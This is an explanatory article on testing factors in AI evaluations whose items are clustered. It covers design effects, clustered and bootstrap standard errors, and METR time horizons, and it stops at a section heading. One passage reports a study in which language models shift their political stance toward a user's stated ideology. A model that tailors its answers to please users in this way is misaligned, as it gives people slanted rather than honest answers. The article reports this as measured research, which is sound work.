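# Testing whether a factor explains differences between AI evaluation items that are not independent

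## What the test asks and how dependence misleads it

An evaluation of an AI model is a collection of tasks and a rule for scoring the model's response to each one. Each scored task is called an item, and it can be a question, a prompt, or a longer job that the model works through step by step as an agent. Scores differ from item to item, and a factor is a variable that might explain the differences, such as the wording of a prompt, the time a person would need for the same task, or a quantity computed from the model's internal activations. An experimenter can set a factor (for example, by adding a warning to half the prompts), measure it (the length of each question), or estimate it from data, in which case it is called a learned factor.

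Testing a factor means checking whether its relationship with the scores is stronger than chance would produce. The standard tests assume that items are independent, meaning that the unexplained part of one item's score doesn't help predict the unexplained part of another's. Items in AI evaluations are often not independent. For example, ten questions about one passage share that passage's difficulty, and fifty prompts built from one template share its quirks. A naive test, which treats every observation as independent, then counts the same evidence several times.

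### The question as a regression

Regression, the usual tool for such questions, writes each score as a sum:

score of item i = a + b × (factor for item i) + error for item i

The slope b is the change in expected score when the factor rises by one unit. If the factor takes only two values, 0 for the old prompt wording and 1 for the new, b is the difference between two average scores. The error covers everything else that makes an item easy or hard. For scores that are only right or wrong, researchers often use logistic regression, which has the same structure except that b is the change in the log odds of a correct answer. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression to Claude Opus 4.6's answers to multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance. Each extra arithmetic or comparison operation in a question was associated with 47 percent lower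 odds of a correct answer, while the number of answer options made no detectable difference.

The null hypothesis is that b is zero. Even when it is true, the estimate of b from a finite set of items will differ from zero, so a researcher needs to know how large a difference to expect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value over many such draws. For an average of n independent scores, it is the square root of (variance of the scores ÷ n). A model that answers 70 percent of 1,000 independent questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

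Dividing the estimated slope by its standard error gives a z-score, and the p-value is the probability of a z-score at least that far from zero if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction. The false positive rate is the share of true null hypotheses that a test rejects, which is 5 percent for a sound test at this threshold. Achieving that rate depends on an accurate standard error. If the computed standard error is half the true value, every z-score doubles and the test rejects about a third of true null hypotheses.

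### How much a correlated item is worth

A cluster is a group of observations that resemble each other because they share a source, such as a passage or a template. The intracluster correlation, r, measures the resemblance. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters,

r = variance between clusters ÷ (variance between clusters + variance within clusters),

and under the usual model it is also the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. At r = 0 membership of a cluster tells a researcher nothing about a score. At r = 1 all scores in a cluster are identical.

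The cost of the resemblance follows from a short calculation. Take m items from one cluster, each with variance V, where every pair has correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of m variances V and m(m − 1) covariances rV. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(V ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The part before the bracket is the variance if the items were independent. The bracket is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965 as the ratio of an estimate's actual variance to its variance under simple random sampling. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models and notes that the average cluster size is a reasonable substitute for m when clusters differ in size. Standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect, so a value of 1.5 widens a confidence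 interval by about 22.5 percent.

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would yield the same precision. A single cluster never gives more precision than 1/r independent items, however many items it contains. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same item ten times, and the intracluster correlation of the ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across 21 combinations of model and prompt. Ten ratings therefore gave only as much precision as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

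Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are huge. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) treats the 14 subject categories of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of 12,032 questions, as clusters averaging about 859 questions. The median intracluster correlation was only 0.001, but the design effect was 1.88, and it reached 31.5 for one pair of models.

Two published estimates of the effect of dependence may be too high. For *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) estimated that treating 6,750 runs of 225 short scenarios as independent made standard errors about 5.5 times too small. That factor is the square root of 30, the number of runs per scenario, so it describes the worst case, in which all runs of a scenario agree perfectly. In the maintenance benchmark, De Silva and colleagues derived 5,180 questions from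 118 engineering rules, about 44 per rule, and reported an intracluster correlation of 0.896. This implies a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of about 130. But they also reported that a model's accuracy varied across rules with a standard deviation of 0.222, which for a model with 75 percent accuracy corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.25. Their confidence intervals, computed with the rule as the unit, were 3.2 times wider than the naive ones, close to the ratio of √(1 + 43 × 0.25) ≈ 3.4 expected from the lower correlation. The effective sample was probably nearer 500 than 130, and both are far below 5,180. The reported correlation may have been confused with the reliability of a rule's average over 44 questions, which would be roughly 0.9.

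The effective sample size is also only an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about tests that try to provoke harmful output, where prompts come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. Putting an effective sample size into a formula for counts of rare events is a first-order shortcut. A beta-binomial model, which lets each cluster have its own failure probability, is more principled. The paper's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. For one of the four, the model misbehaved in about half of its sampled responses, so the failures were concentrated in particular prompts rather than spread evenly.

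### When the factor varies within clusters

Kish's formula concerns an average. For a slope, the arrangement of the factor matters as well. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the version that the economist Brent Moulton made well known:

design effect for a slope ≈ 1 + (m − 1) × (intracluster correlation of the factor) × (intracluster correlation of the errors)

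The worst case is a factor that is constant within clusters, such as the topic of a passage when the clusters are passages. Its intracluster correlation is 1, so the formula reduces to Kish's. In a 1990 example, Moulton regressed the log earnings of 18,946 American workers on characteristics of the states they lived in. The errors of two workers in the same state had a correlation of only 0.032, but with 387 workers per state on average, this multiplied the variance by 13.3 and the standard error by about 3.7. When clusters differ in size, using the average size understates the problem, so Cameron and Miller add the variance of the cluster sizes, divided by their mean, to m − 1.

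If the factor is distributed across items without regard to clusters, its intracluster correlation is close to zero and the naive standard error for the slope is about right, however strongly the errors are correlated. If every cluster contains the same mix of factor values, the correction changes sign. Suppose a cluster has 20 questions, ten with the new prompt wording and ten with the old. Of the 19 other questions in the cluster, nine share a given question's wording and ten do not, so the intracluster correlation of the factor is (9 − 10)/19, or −1/19. In general, for clusters of m items, it is −1/(m − 1), and the design effect becomes 1 − r, where r is the correlation of the errors. The difficulty that the 20 questions share affects both wordings equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. The naive standard error still includes that shared difficulty as noise, which makes the test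 too conservative.

Both cases occur in medical trials that run in several hospitals. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) gives the design effect for a two-valued factor as 1 + (S − 1)r, where S grows as the mix of the two groups differs more from one hospital to the next. The paper compares three hypothetical studies with the same ten hospitals, the same overall quarter of patients in one group and the same correlation r of 0.10. The design effect was 0.91 when every hospital had nearly the same mix, 1.48 when the mix was uneven, and 4.28 when each hospital contained patients from only one group. Excess caution is also a problem, though usually a smaller one, because it makes the test miss more real effects. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* considers trials with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Ignoring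 the hospitals in a balanced trial lowers that chance by 0.4 percentage points at a correlation of 0.01, 4.3 points at 0.10 and 12.1 points at 0.25.

Different factors in the same dataset can need different corrections. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models 120 questions, such as who the best estate agent in a city is, five times each and recorded whether each answer named a person. Each question produced 20 responses, whose intracluster correlation of 0.258 gives a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample of 407 out of 2,400. Language is constant within each question. On nine questions that existed in both English and a local language, 36.7 percent of responses to the English versions named a person, compared with 15.6 percent for the translations. Treating these as 360 independent responses gives a z of about 4.6 and a p-value of about 0.000005, while Żatuchin's clustered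 test gives p = 0.074. The model, by contrast, varies within every question, since all four models answered all 120. Dividing the sample by 5.90 before comparing the models would therefore move the p-value in the wrong direction.

The figure 1 − r holds only if the factor has much the same effect in every cluster. Balance removes the difficulty that a cluster's items share, but not variation between clusters in the size of the effect. Two models that answer identical questions form a perfectly balanced comparison, yet one may be better on some topics and worse on others, and then the differences between their scores are correlated within topics. This happened in the maintenance benchmark, where a test over individual questions gave p = 0.15 for the difference between the top two models and a test over rules gave p = 0.51. Kotawala's design effects for MMLU-Pro also concern differences between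 paired models. Of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten, the number whose gap was too small for the benchmark to detect reliably rose from four to six after allowing for the subjects.

### A thousand questions in fifty groups

Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions in 50 groups of 20, and the errors of two questions from the same group have a correlation of 0.2. A researcher regresses the scores on a factor that is constant within groups and obtains a naive z of 3.0, with p = 0.003. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ 4.8, or about 208. The true standard error is √4.8 ≈ 2.19 times the naive one. The corrected z is 3.0 ÷ 2.19 = 1.37, with p = 0.17, so the evidence is weak, although it first looked strong. If the factor had no effect, the naive test would still give a significant result at the 0.05 threshold about 37 percent of the time.

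The same naive z of 3.0 leads to quite different conclusions when the factor has a different arrangement:

| Arrangement of the factor | Its intracluster correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Corrected z | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant within each group | 1 | 4.8 | 208 | 1.37 | 0.17 |
| Partly shared within groups | 0.5 | 2.9 | 345 | 1.76 | 0.08 |
| Unrelated to the groups | 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.003 |
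| Balanced within each group | −1/19 | 0.8 | 1,250 | 3.35 | 0.0008 |

For the constant factor, writing more questions about the same 50 sources would hardly help. With 100 questions per group, 5,000 in all, the effective sample size would rise only from 208 to 240, and it could never pass 250. Doubling the number of groups to 100, with 20 questions in each, would raise it to 417.

### Dependence of other kinds

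These formulas assume one correlation for every pair of items in a cluster and none between clusters. Montes-Rojas (2016), in *An equicorrelation Moulton factor in the presence of arbitrary intra-cluster correlation*, warns that standard errors built on a single correlation can mislead when the real pattern is irregular. The design effect is most useful for judging how serious a problem is. For the test itself, researchers usually prefer clustered standard errors, which allow any pattern of correlation inside a cluster. They still have to decide what the clusters are. Didenko and colleagues cite Abadie and co-authors, who argue that this choice depends on how the researcher sampled the items and assigned the factor, not just on whether the items are correlated.

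Dependence in AI evaluations takes three broad forms. In the simplest, items fall into separate groups, such as questions that each belong to one passage. In the second, items form a network of similarity without clear borders, such as prompts that paraphrase each other to varying degrees, or models that share ancestors and training data. In the third, items form a sequence, such as the words of a text or the stages of a training run, and neighbouring observations resemble each other, which is called autocorrelation. Dividing a network or a sequence into groups places some similar items in different groups, which the test assumes are independent. Shuffling the factor's values at random and recomputing the slope does not solve the problem either, because a shuffle is a fair comparison only if the rearranged data are as probable as the original under the null hypothesis, a condition called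 exchangeability.

A learned factor can cause a separate problem, even when the items are independent. If a researcher searches a model's activations for the direction that best separates successes from failures, that direction will partly fit accidental features of the items used in the search. Testing it on the same items then gives a slope that is too large, and a wider standard error does not correct this. The researcher has to repeat the fitting inside the test or use new items, which must come from new clusters if the items are clustered.

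## Clustered standard errors on reading and multilingual benchmarks

Questions in reading-comprehension benchmarks form clear clusters, because each passage has several questions. Some multilingual benchmarks have a similar structure, because they contain the same problem in many languages. In 2024, Miller compared the naive and clustered standard errors of a model's average score on three benchmarks of these kinds. DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, RACE-H takes its passages and questions from high-school English exams, and MGSM contains 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages.

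### The formula term by term

Let s̄ be the average score over n questions, and let u, the residual, be a question's score minus s̄. As in the derivation of the design effect, the variance of the average is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of scores, including each score paired with itself, divided by n². There are n² of these covariances and only n scores, so a researcher cannot estimate each one separately. The clustered method sets the covariance to zero for every pair of questions from different clusters. For pairs within a cluster, it uses the product of the two residuals. One such product is a very poor estimate of a covariance, but the errors average out over many clusters. The result is

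clustered variance = (1/n²) × [sum of u² over all questions + sum of u × u′ over pairs of different questions in the same cluster]

where the second sum counts each pair in both orders. The first sum gives the naive variance, apart from a negligible factor of n/(n − 1). The second sum is the correction. It is positive if questions about one passage tend to be right or wrong together and close to zero if they are unrelated. The two sums together cover every pair within a cluster, so the bracket equals the sum of the squared cluster totals:

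clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum of U² over all clusters)

where U is the total of the residuals in a cluster.

For example, suppose a model answers five questions on each of four passages and gets 5, 4, 2 and 1 right. Its average is 60 percent, or three per passage, so the passages differ from the average by 2, 1, −1 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 10, and the clustered standard error is √10 ÷ 20, or 15.8 percentage points. The naive standard error is 11.0 points. If the model had got three right on every passage, all four differences would be zero and so would the clustered standard error, which is absurd for a test of 20 questions and shows why the method needs many clusters.

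### Results for three benchmarks

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models from 2024. The first six columns of figures below come from his paper or follow directly from its counts. The last three are calculated from those figures using the design effect formula.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Questions per cluster | Naive standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio | Implied design effect | Implied intracluster correlation | Effective sample size |
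|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but only about a third of RACE-H's effective sample size. The 95 percent confidence interval for a DROP score is ±2.6 points with clustered standard errors and ±0.9 points with naive ones. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta had published for its Llama 3 models on reading benchmarks were probably too narrow.

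The correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 were calculated by squaring the ratio to get the design effect, setting that equal to 1 + (m − 1)r, and solving for r. This assumes that every pair of questions in a cluster has the same correlation and that all clusters are the average size. The size assumption holds for MGSM, where every problem has ten versions. For DROP it probably makes the correlation too high, because large clusters contribute more than their share to the variance. If the number of questions per passage had a standard deviation of 10, for instance, the same ratio would imply a correlation of about 0.39. The question and cluster counts come from a separate illustration in which Miller uses fictional scores, so the calculation also assumes that his models answered the full sets of questions.

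These correlations depend on the model as well as the benchmark. A newer model may make most of its mistakes on a few difficult passages or spread them across many, so the ratio of 3.05 cannot be used to estimate its standard error on DROP.

### Testing a factor with the sandwich estimator

A test of a factor needs the standard error of a slope. Let d be a question's factor value minus the average factor value. Ordinary regression estimates the slope as the sum of d × score divided by the sum of d². The difference between this estimate and the true slope is the sum of d × error divided by the sum of d², so the uncertainty comes from the errors in the numerator. Treating pairs of errors in the same way as before gives

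clustered variance of the slope = [sum over clusters of (total of d × u in the cluster)²] ÷ (sum of d²)²

where u is now the residual from the regression. With several factors, the sums become matrices:

(X′X)⁻¹ × [sum over clusters of X_c′ u_c u_c′ X_c] × (X′X)⁻¹

Here X has one row per question and one column per factor (plus a column of ones), X_c contains the rows for cluster c, and u_c contains that cluster's residuals. Statisticians call this the sandwich estimator because the same matrix appears on both sides of the sum over clusters. Miller derives his formula for the standard error of the average score by reducing X to a single column of ones, which turns each outer matrix into 1/n. Clustering changes only the standard error, not the estimated slope.

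MGSM shows how much the standard error depends on how a factor is arranged across clusters. Suppose a researcher asks whether problems about percentages are harder than others. All ten versions of a problem have the same value of d, so the cluster contributes d multiplied by the sum of its ten residuals, and anything else that makes the problem hard is counted ten times. With a correlation of 0.28, the standard error is 1.88 times the naive one, the same ratio as for the average score.

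Now suppose we test whether the model does worse in Swahili, one of the ten languages. In every problem, d is 0.9 for the Swahili version and −0.1 for each of the nine others. These values add up to zero, so any difficulty that all ten versions share cancels out. If the Swahili penalty is the same for every problem, the design effect is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 and the true standard error is about 15 percent smaller than the naive one. A naive z-score of 2.5 (p = 0.012) would become 2.95 (p = 0.003) for Swahili, compared with 1.33 (p = 0.18) for the percentage problems.

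The sandwich formula covers both cases, so the researcher doesn't have to know in advance which one applies. It also accounts for a penalty that varies across problems. If Swahili hurts the model's performance badly on some problems and not at all on others, the cluster totals of d × u spread out and the standard error rises.

### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each question. The clustered standard error has the same form as before, with differences in place of scores:

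paired clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of D²)

where D is the cluster's total of (difference on the question − average difference).

Miller illustrates this with two invented models that score 75.3 and 78.0 percent on MGSM. Each has a naive standard error of 0.9 points, so the 2.7-point gap has a z-score of about 2.1 in an unpaired test and looks significant. Clustering by problem raises the standard errors to 1.6 and 1.5 points and lowers the z-score to 1.2. The paired clustered test recovers some of the lost precision, with a standard error of 1.7 points for the gap and a z-score of 1.6. The confidence interval for the first model's score minus the second's is −6.1 to +0.7 points, so the gap could still be noise.

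Miller understates the gain from pairing in one of his other examples. He considers two models whose question scores have a variance of 1/12 each and a correlation of 0.5, and says that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third. By his own formula, it falls by half, from 1/6 to 1/12 before dividing by the number of questions. He then uses the wrong value to calculate how many independent questions an evaluation needs to detect a three-point difference with 80 percent probability, and gets 969. The correct answer is about 727.

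### Repeated answers to one question

A language model's answers are usually partly random, so researchers often ask it the same question several times. The answers to one question then form a cluster. Miller warns against pooling all answers as if they were independent and recommends first averaging the answers to each question. Clustering the individual answers by question gives practically the same standard error. With n questions and K answers to each, the residuals in a cluster sum to K times the residual of that question's average, and dividing by nK answers instead of n questions cancels the K.

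Averaging several answers to each question reduces the variance from randomness in the answers but not the variance between questions. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6, so two answers to the same question have a correlation of 1/3. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, four times by half and six times by five ninths, and the reduction can never exceed two thirds.

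*evalci*, a Python library for comparing evaluations (Chandrahas, 2026), applies the same principle with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters with replacement. Miller's threefold increase in standard errors comes from different DROP questions about shared passages, although Chandrahas attributes it in the accompanying paper to repeated sampling of the same item.

*Establishing best practices in large language model research* reanalysed data from an earlier investigation into whether a language model was biased when it reviewed medical abstracts. The earlier investigation had reported a small but highly significant effect. However, repeated responses to the same prompt had an intracluster correlation of 0.69, and ignoring this inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. A random effects analysis, which gives each group of responses its own deviation from the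 average, found no evidence of bias. The earlier investigation was apparently a paper in the medical journal JAMA, because *Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses*, a conference abstract by Gallo, Goh and colleagues on the same problem, describes its case study that way.

A hundredfold inflation of the variance implies about 145 or more responses per group, if the groups were of similar size. At a correlation of 0.69, the responses from one group carry at most as much information as 1.45 independent responses, however many there are. The inflation also means that the naive standard errors were at least ten times too small for any factor that was constant within a group, so a z-score of 5 would shrink to 0.5 or less.

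### Choosing the clusters

The formula does not determine which clusters to use, and items can often be grouped in several ways. A DROP answer belongs to a question, a passage and perhaps a topic. Miller's source for clustered standard errors, *When should you adjust standard errors for clustering?* by the economist Alberto Abadie and his co-authors, gives two reasons to cluster. The researcher may have sampled whole clusters from a larger population of clusters, or may have assigned the factor to whole clusters rather than to individual items. Finding that clustering makes the standard error larger is not a sufficient reason to cluster.

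If an experiment adds a warning to half of DROP's questions, the right clustering depends on how the researcher assigns the warning and which passages the conclusion covers. If the researcher tosses a coin for each question and wants to know the effect on these 588 passages only, no clustering is necessary, however similar the questions about one passage are. If the researcher tosses one coin per passage, all the questions about a passage receive the same treatment, so the passage is the right cluster. The same is true if the conclusion is about passages in general, because the 588 are then a sample and the warning may work better on some passages than on others.

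Most claims about benchmarks are general in this sense, and for DROP the units drawn from Miller's larger population are passages. When clusters are nested, clustering at the highest level the design calls for also covers the levels below it. Clustering by passage therefore accounts for repeated answers to a question as well as for several questions about one passage. The drawback of clustering at a higher level than the design requires is that it leaves fewer clusters. For MMLU-Pro, whether to cluster by its 14 subjects depends on the claim. A conclusion about those subjects alone does not require it, but a conclusion about academic subjects in general does, and 14 is a small sample.

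Sometimes the design suggests two groupings that are not nested. Suppose a researcher asks whether MGSM scores rise with the amount of training text available in a language. All 250 problems in a language share one value of this factor, so the language is a cluster. Each problem is also sampled from a larger population and appears in ten languages, so the problem is a cluster too.

### Items with two kinds of cluster

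Two-way clustering handles such designs. It keeps the product of residuals for every pair of observations that share either grouping and sets the rest to zero. Adding the two one-way variances counts pairs that share both groupings twice, so the formula subtracts them once:

two-way variance = variance clustered by the first grouping + variance clustered by the second − variance clustered by their combination

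*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study whether language models shift their political stance towards the user's. The models answered survey questions after reading a short user biography. Each biography gave the user's race, gender and age (for example, "I am a Black man in my 40s"), education, and ideology (liberal, conservative or neutral). A separate regression for each of eight models used these five attributes as factors and had 273,000 to 313,000 rows. There were 2,700 biographies and 116 usable questions, so each question recurred in up to 2,700 rows and each biography in up to 116.

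Two-way clustering increased the standard errors of the 176 coefficients by a median factor of 2.8. Twenty-eight coefficients lost significance: 18 for race, six for age and four for education. All 16 ideology coefficients remained significant at p < 0.001, and every gender coefficient at p < 0.05. One age coefficient became significant only after clustering, which sometimes reduces a standard error.

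The ideology coefficients were large enough to remain statistically significant even though their standard errors grew by factors of 8 to 19. Liberal and conservative biographies produced average stances between 0.61 and 1.48 points apart on a five-point scale. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that ideology is constant within a biography, so its effective sample size cannot exceed the 2,700 biographies. This cannot fully explain the largest increases, because with 116 rows per biography, clustering by biography alone would multiply a standard error by at most about √116, or 10.8. Most of the variance behind a factor of 19 must come from the survey questions, which suggests that a user's stated ideology moves the answers much more on some questions than on others.

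The study also tested two changes to the wording of the questions. One treatment replaced a contested term with its rival, such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". The other built a politically slanted assumption into the question. Ten models, two response formats and two treatments gave 40 estimated effects, all significant in paired tests over 23 combinations of topic and country. Those combinations are not independent, because six topics appear in all three countries and a seventh in two. With standard errors clustered by the ten topics, 38 effects remained significant. The exceptions were the effects of slanted assumptions on multiple-choice answers by Command A (0.37 points, p = 0.10) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.34 points, p = 0.16).

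The study's clustered p-values match those from a normal distribution, which is too lenient with only ten clusters. A common correction is to use a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which raises the z-score threshold from 1.96 to 2.26. Based on the published estimates and standard errors, the same 38 effects remain significant.

### Coverage in small evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to Miller's approach for small benchmarks. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent quantities is approximately normally distributed, which justifies intervals of 1.96 standard errors in each direction, clustered or not. Bowyer et al. accept these intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but the intervals tend to be too narrow for the many specialised benchmarks with only tens or hundreds.

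Their evidence comes from simulations in which they knew the true accuracy. For each experiment they drew 100 true accuracies and generated 200 datasets from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, 80,000 datasets in total. They measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. With independent questions, nominal 95 percent intervals had 92.5 percent coverage at 100 questions and worse coverage at smaller sizes.

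In the clustered simulation, the model has an overall accuracy θ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a concentration d, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Each cluster then receives its own accuracy from a beta distribution with mean θ, and a larger d keeps these accuracies closer together. In small datasets, neither the naive nor the clustered interval achieved its nominal coverage. The clustered interval falls short partly because its standard error uses residuals measured from the estimated average, which lies closer to the data than the true average does, so the cluster totals are too small. The standard error also varies widely from one small dataset to the next, and the multiplier of 1.96 does not account for this variation.

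Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian interval based on the same layered model. Given θ and d, the number of correct answers in a cluster follows a beta-binomial distribution, so a researcher needs only the number of questions and correct answers for each cluster. The procedure takes four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the starting distributions above.
2. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed cluster results, multiplied over all clusters.
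3. Resample the values of θ in proportion to these weights.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95 percent interval.

The calculation takes a fraction of a second, and it was the only method in the comparison with accurate coverage at every size.

The comparison favours the Bayesian method, however, because the simulated data came from the distributions that the method assumes, which guarantees that its intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues partly addressed this by drawing the true accuracies from other distributions, concentrated around 17, 50 or 83 percent, and by fixing them at 50, 80 and 95 percent. Coverage stayed close to the nominal level. But the cluster accuracies still followed a beta distribution, so these checks don't show what happens when clusters differ in some other way, such as when a few passages are impossible and many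 are easy.

Questions within the simulated clusters were also strongly correlated, with an intracluster correlation of 1/(1 + d), which averages about 0.6. That is close to the estimate for DROP and far above the 0.1 for RACE-H, so the naive intervals would fail less badly on many benchmarks. For the clustered intervals, the number of clusters matters more than the number of questions. Miller's three benchmarks each have at least 250 clusters, far too many for the objection to apply, but it would apply to a benchmark of 1,000 questions about ten passages.

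The Bayesian model for clustered data estimates an average score and has no term for a factor. Bowyer and colleagues also offer a paired method for two models that answer the same questions, but it assumes the questions are independent. To test a factor on a small clustered benchmark, a researcher would have to add the factor to the Bayesian model for clustered data, which leads to a mixed model, or use a clustered standard error with a correction for few clusters.

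## Does task length explain whether AI agents succeed?

The clustered standard error of an average or a slope has a simple formula. When a quantity has no such formula, as with a point on a fitted curve, researchers usually estimate its uncertainty by resampling the data. The best-known example of such a quantity in AI evaluation is the time horizon. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced it in March 2025 and reports it in an online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then relates their success to a single factor, the time a skilled person needs for the same task.

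### From task length to a time horizon

METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For each agent separately, METR then fits a logistic curve:

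probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the length at which the formula gives a success probability of one half. Each doubling of length divides the odds of success by 2^β, so a slope of β = 0 would mean that length explains nothing. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Zhao (2026) fitted this curve to METR's public data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. For the ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the slopes ranged from 0.61 (Claude Opus 4.6) to 1.01 (Gemini 3 Pro), so each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by between a third and a half. Zhao gives no intervals for these slopes. But METR's tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, about 16 doublings, and the odds fall about 800-fold over that range even with the shallowest slope. Dependence between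 tasks is unlikely to produce such a large contrast by chance, and it matters more for the precision of h.

### Runs within tasks, tasks within families

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are very short tasks from a set called SWAA. Another 157 come from HCAST, a more varied collection of software tasks, and five are long machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. The tasks belong to 79 families of one to 20 similar tasks, and an agent usually attempts each task six to eight times.

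Repeated runs of a task add much less information than the same number of independent runs would. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks had success probabilities near one half, two runs of the same task would have a correlation of about 0.67, and six runs would give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Across 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs of the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. The expected figure would be about 60 percent if the runs were independent and task length determined the probability of success.

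All runs of a task have the same task length, so the full design effect applies to them. Tasks in the same family can differ in length, but they often require the same skills and tools.

### Resampling families instead of runs

A bootstrap imitates the collection of a new sample by drawing from the observed data with replacement. For METR's families, the cluster bootstrap works as follows:

1. Draw 79 families at random with replacement. Some appear several times, and about 37 percent do not appear at all.
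2. Keep every task and run of each drawn family, once for each time the family was drawn.
3. Fit the curve to these data and record the horizon.
4. Repeat the procedure many times, for instance 1,000.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded horizons as a 95 percent interval.

METR uses a hierarchical version, which draws families, then tasks from each drawn family, then runs from each drawn task, all with replacement, before fitting the curve.

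An invented example shows why the level of resampling matters. Suppose an agent attempts 12 tasks six times each. The tasks are about the same length and belong to six families of two.

| Family | Successes on first task (of 6) | Successes on second task (of 6) | Family success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| B | 6 | 5 | 92% |
| C | 6 | 3 | 75% |
| D | 3 | 0 | 25% |
| E | 1 | 0 | 8% |
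| F | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The agent succeeds in 36 of 72 runs, or 50 percent. The standard error of this figure depends on what the bootstrap draws (the intervals below are 1.96 standard errors in each direction):

| Units resampled | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within each task | 3.0 | 44% to 56% |
| All 72 runs, ignoring tasks | 5.9 | 38% to 62% |
| Tasks, with all their runs | 12.4 | 26% to 74% |
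| Families, with all their tasks and runs | 16.4 | 18% to 82% |
| Families, then tasks, then runs | 17.3 | 16% to 84% |

When a researcher resamples only the runs within each task, family A stays easy and family F stays impossible in every resample. The resulting interval shows how much the score would change if the agent tried the same 12 tasks again. It is far too narrow for a claim about tasks of this kind, because a new sample would contain other families.

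The family bootstrap gives the same standard error as the clustered formula in the previous section. The hierarchical bootstrap gives a slightly larger one because it counts some chance variation twice. The observed differences between families already include some chance variation between tasks and runs, and resampling tasks and runs within families adds it again. Six families are too few for either method to be reliable, as the next section explains.

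### The weight of a large family

METR also weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family has a weight of 4, compared with 1 for a family with one task. The ratio would be 16 to 1 if every task had equal weight, and 1 to 1 if every family did.

Square-root weighting is a compromise that suits moderate correlation. If the m tasks in a family have an intracluster correlation of r, the most precise average gives each task a weight proportional to 1 ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r]. This equals the square-root weight, 1 ÷ √m, when r is 1/(√m + 1), which is 0.33 for a family of four and 0.20 for a family of 16.

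Weighting changes the fitted curve but does not make the naive standard error valid, so METR still needs the bootstrap, and it recalculates the weights in every resample. In a March research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that dropping the weights changed the horizons by less than 10 percent. The weights also determine whether the curve describes a task drawn at random from the suite (equal weight per task) or a task from a family drawn at random (equal weight per family).

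### METR's intervals and the shortage of long tasks

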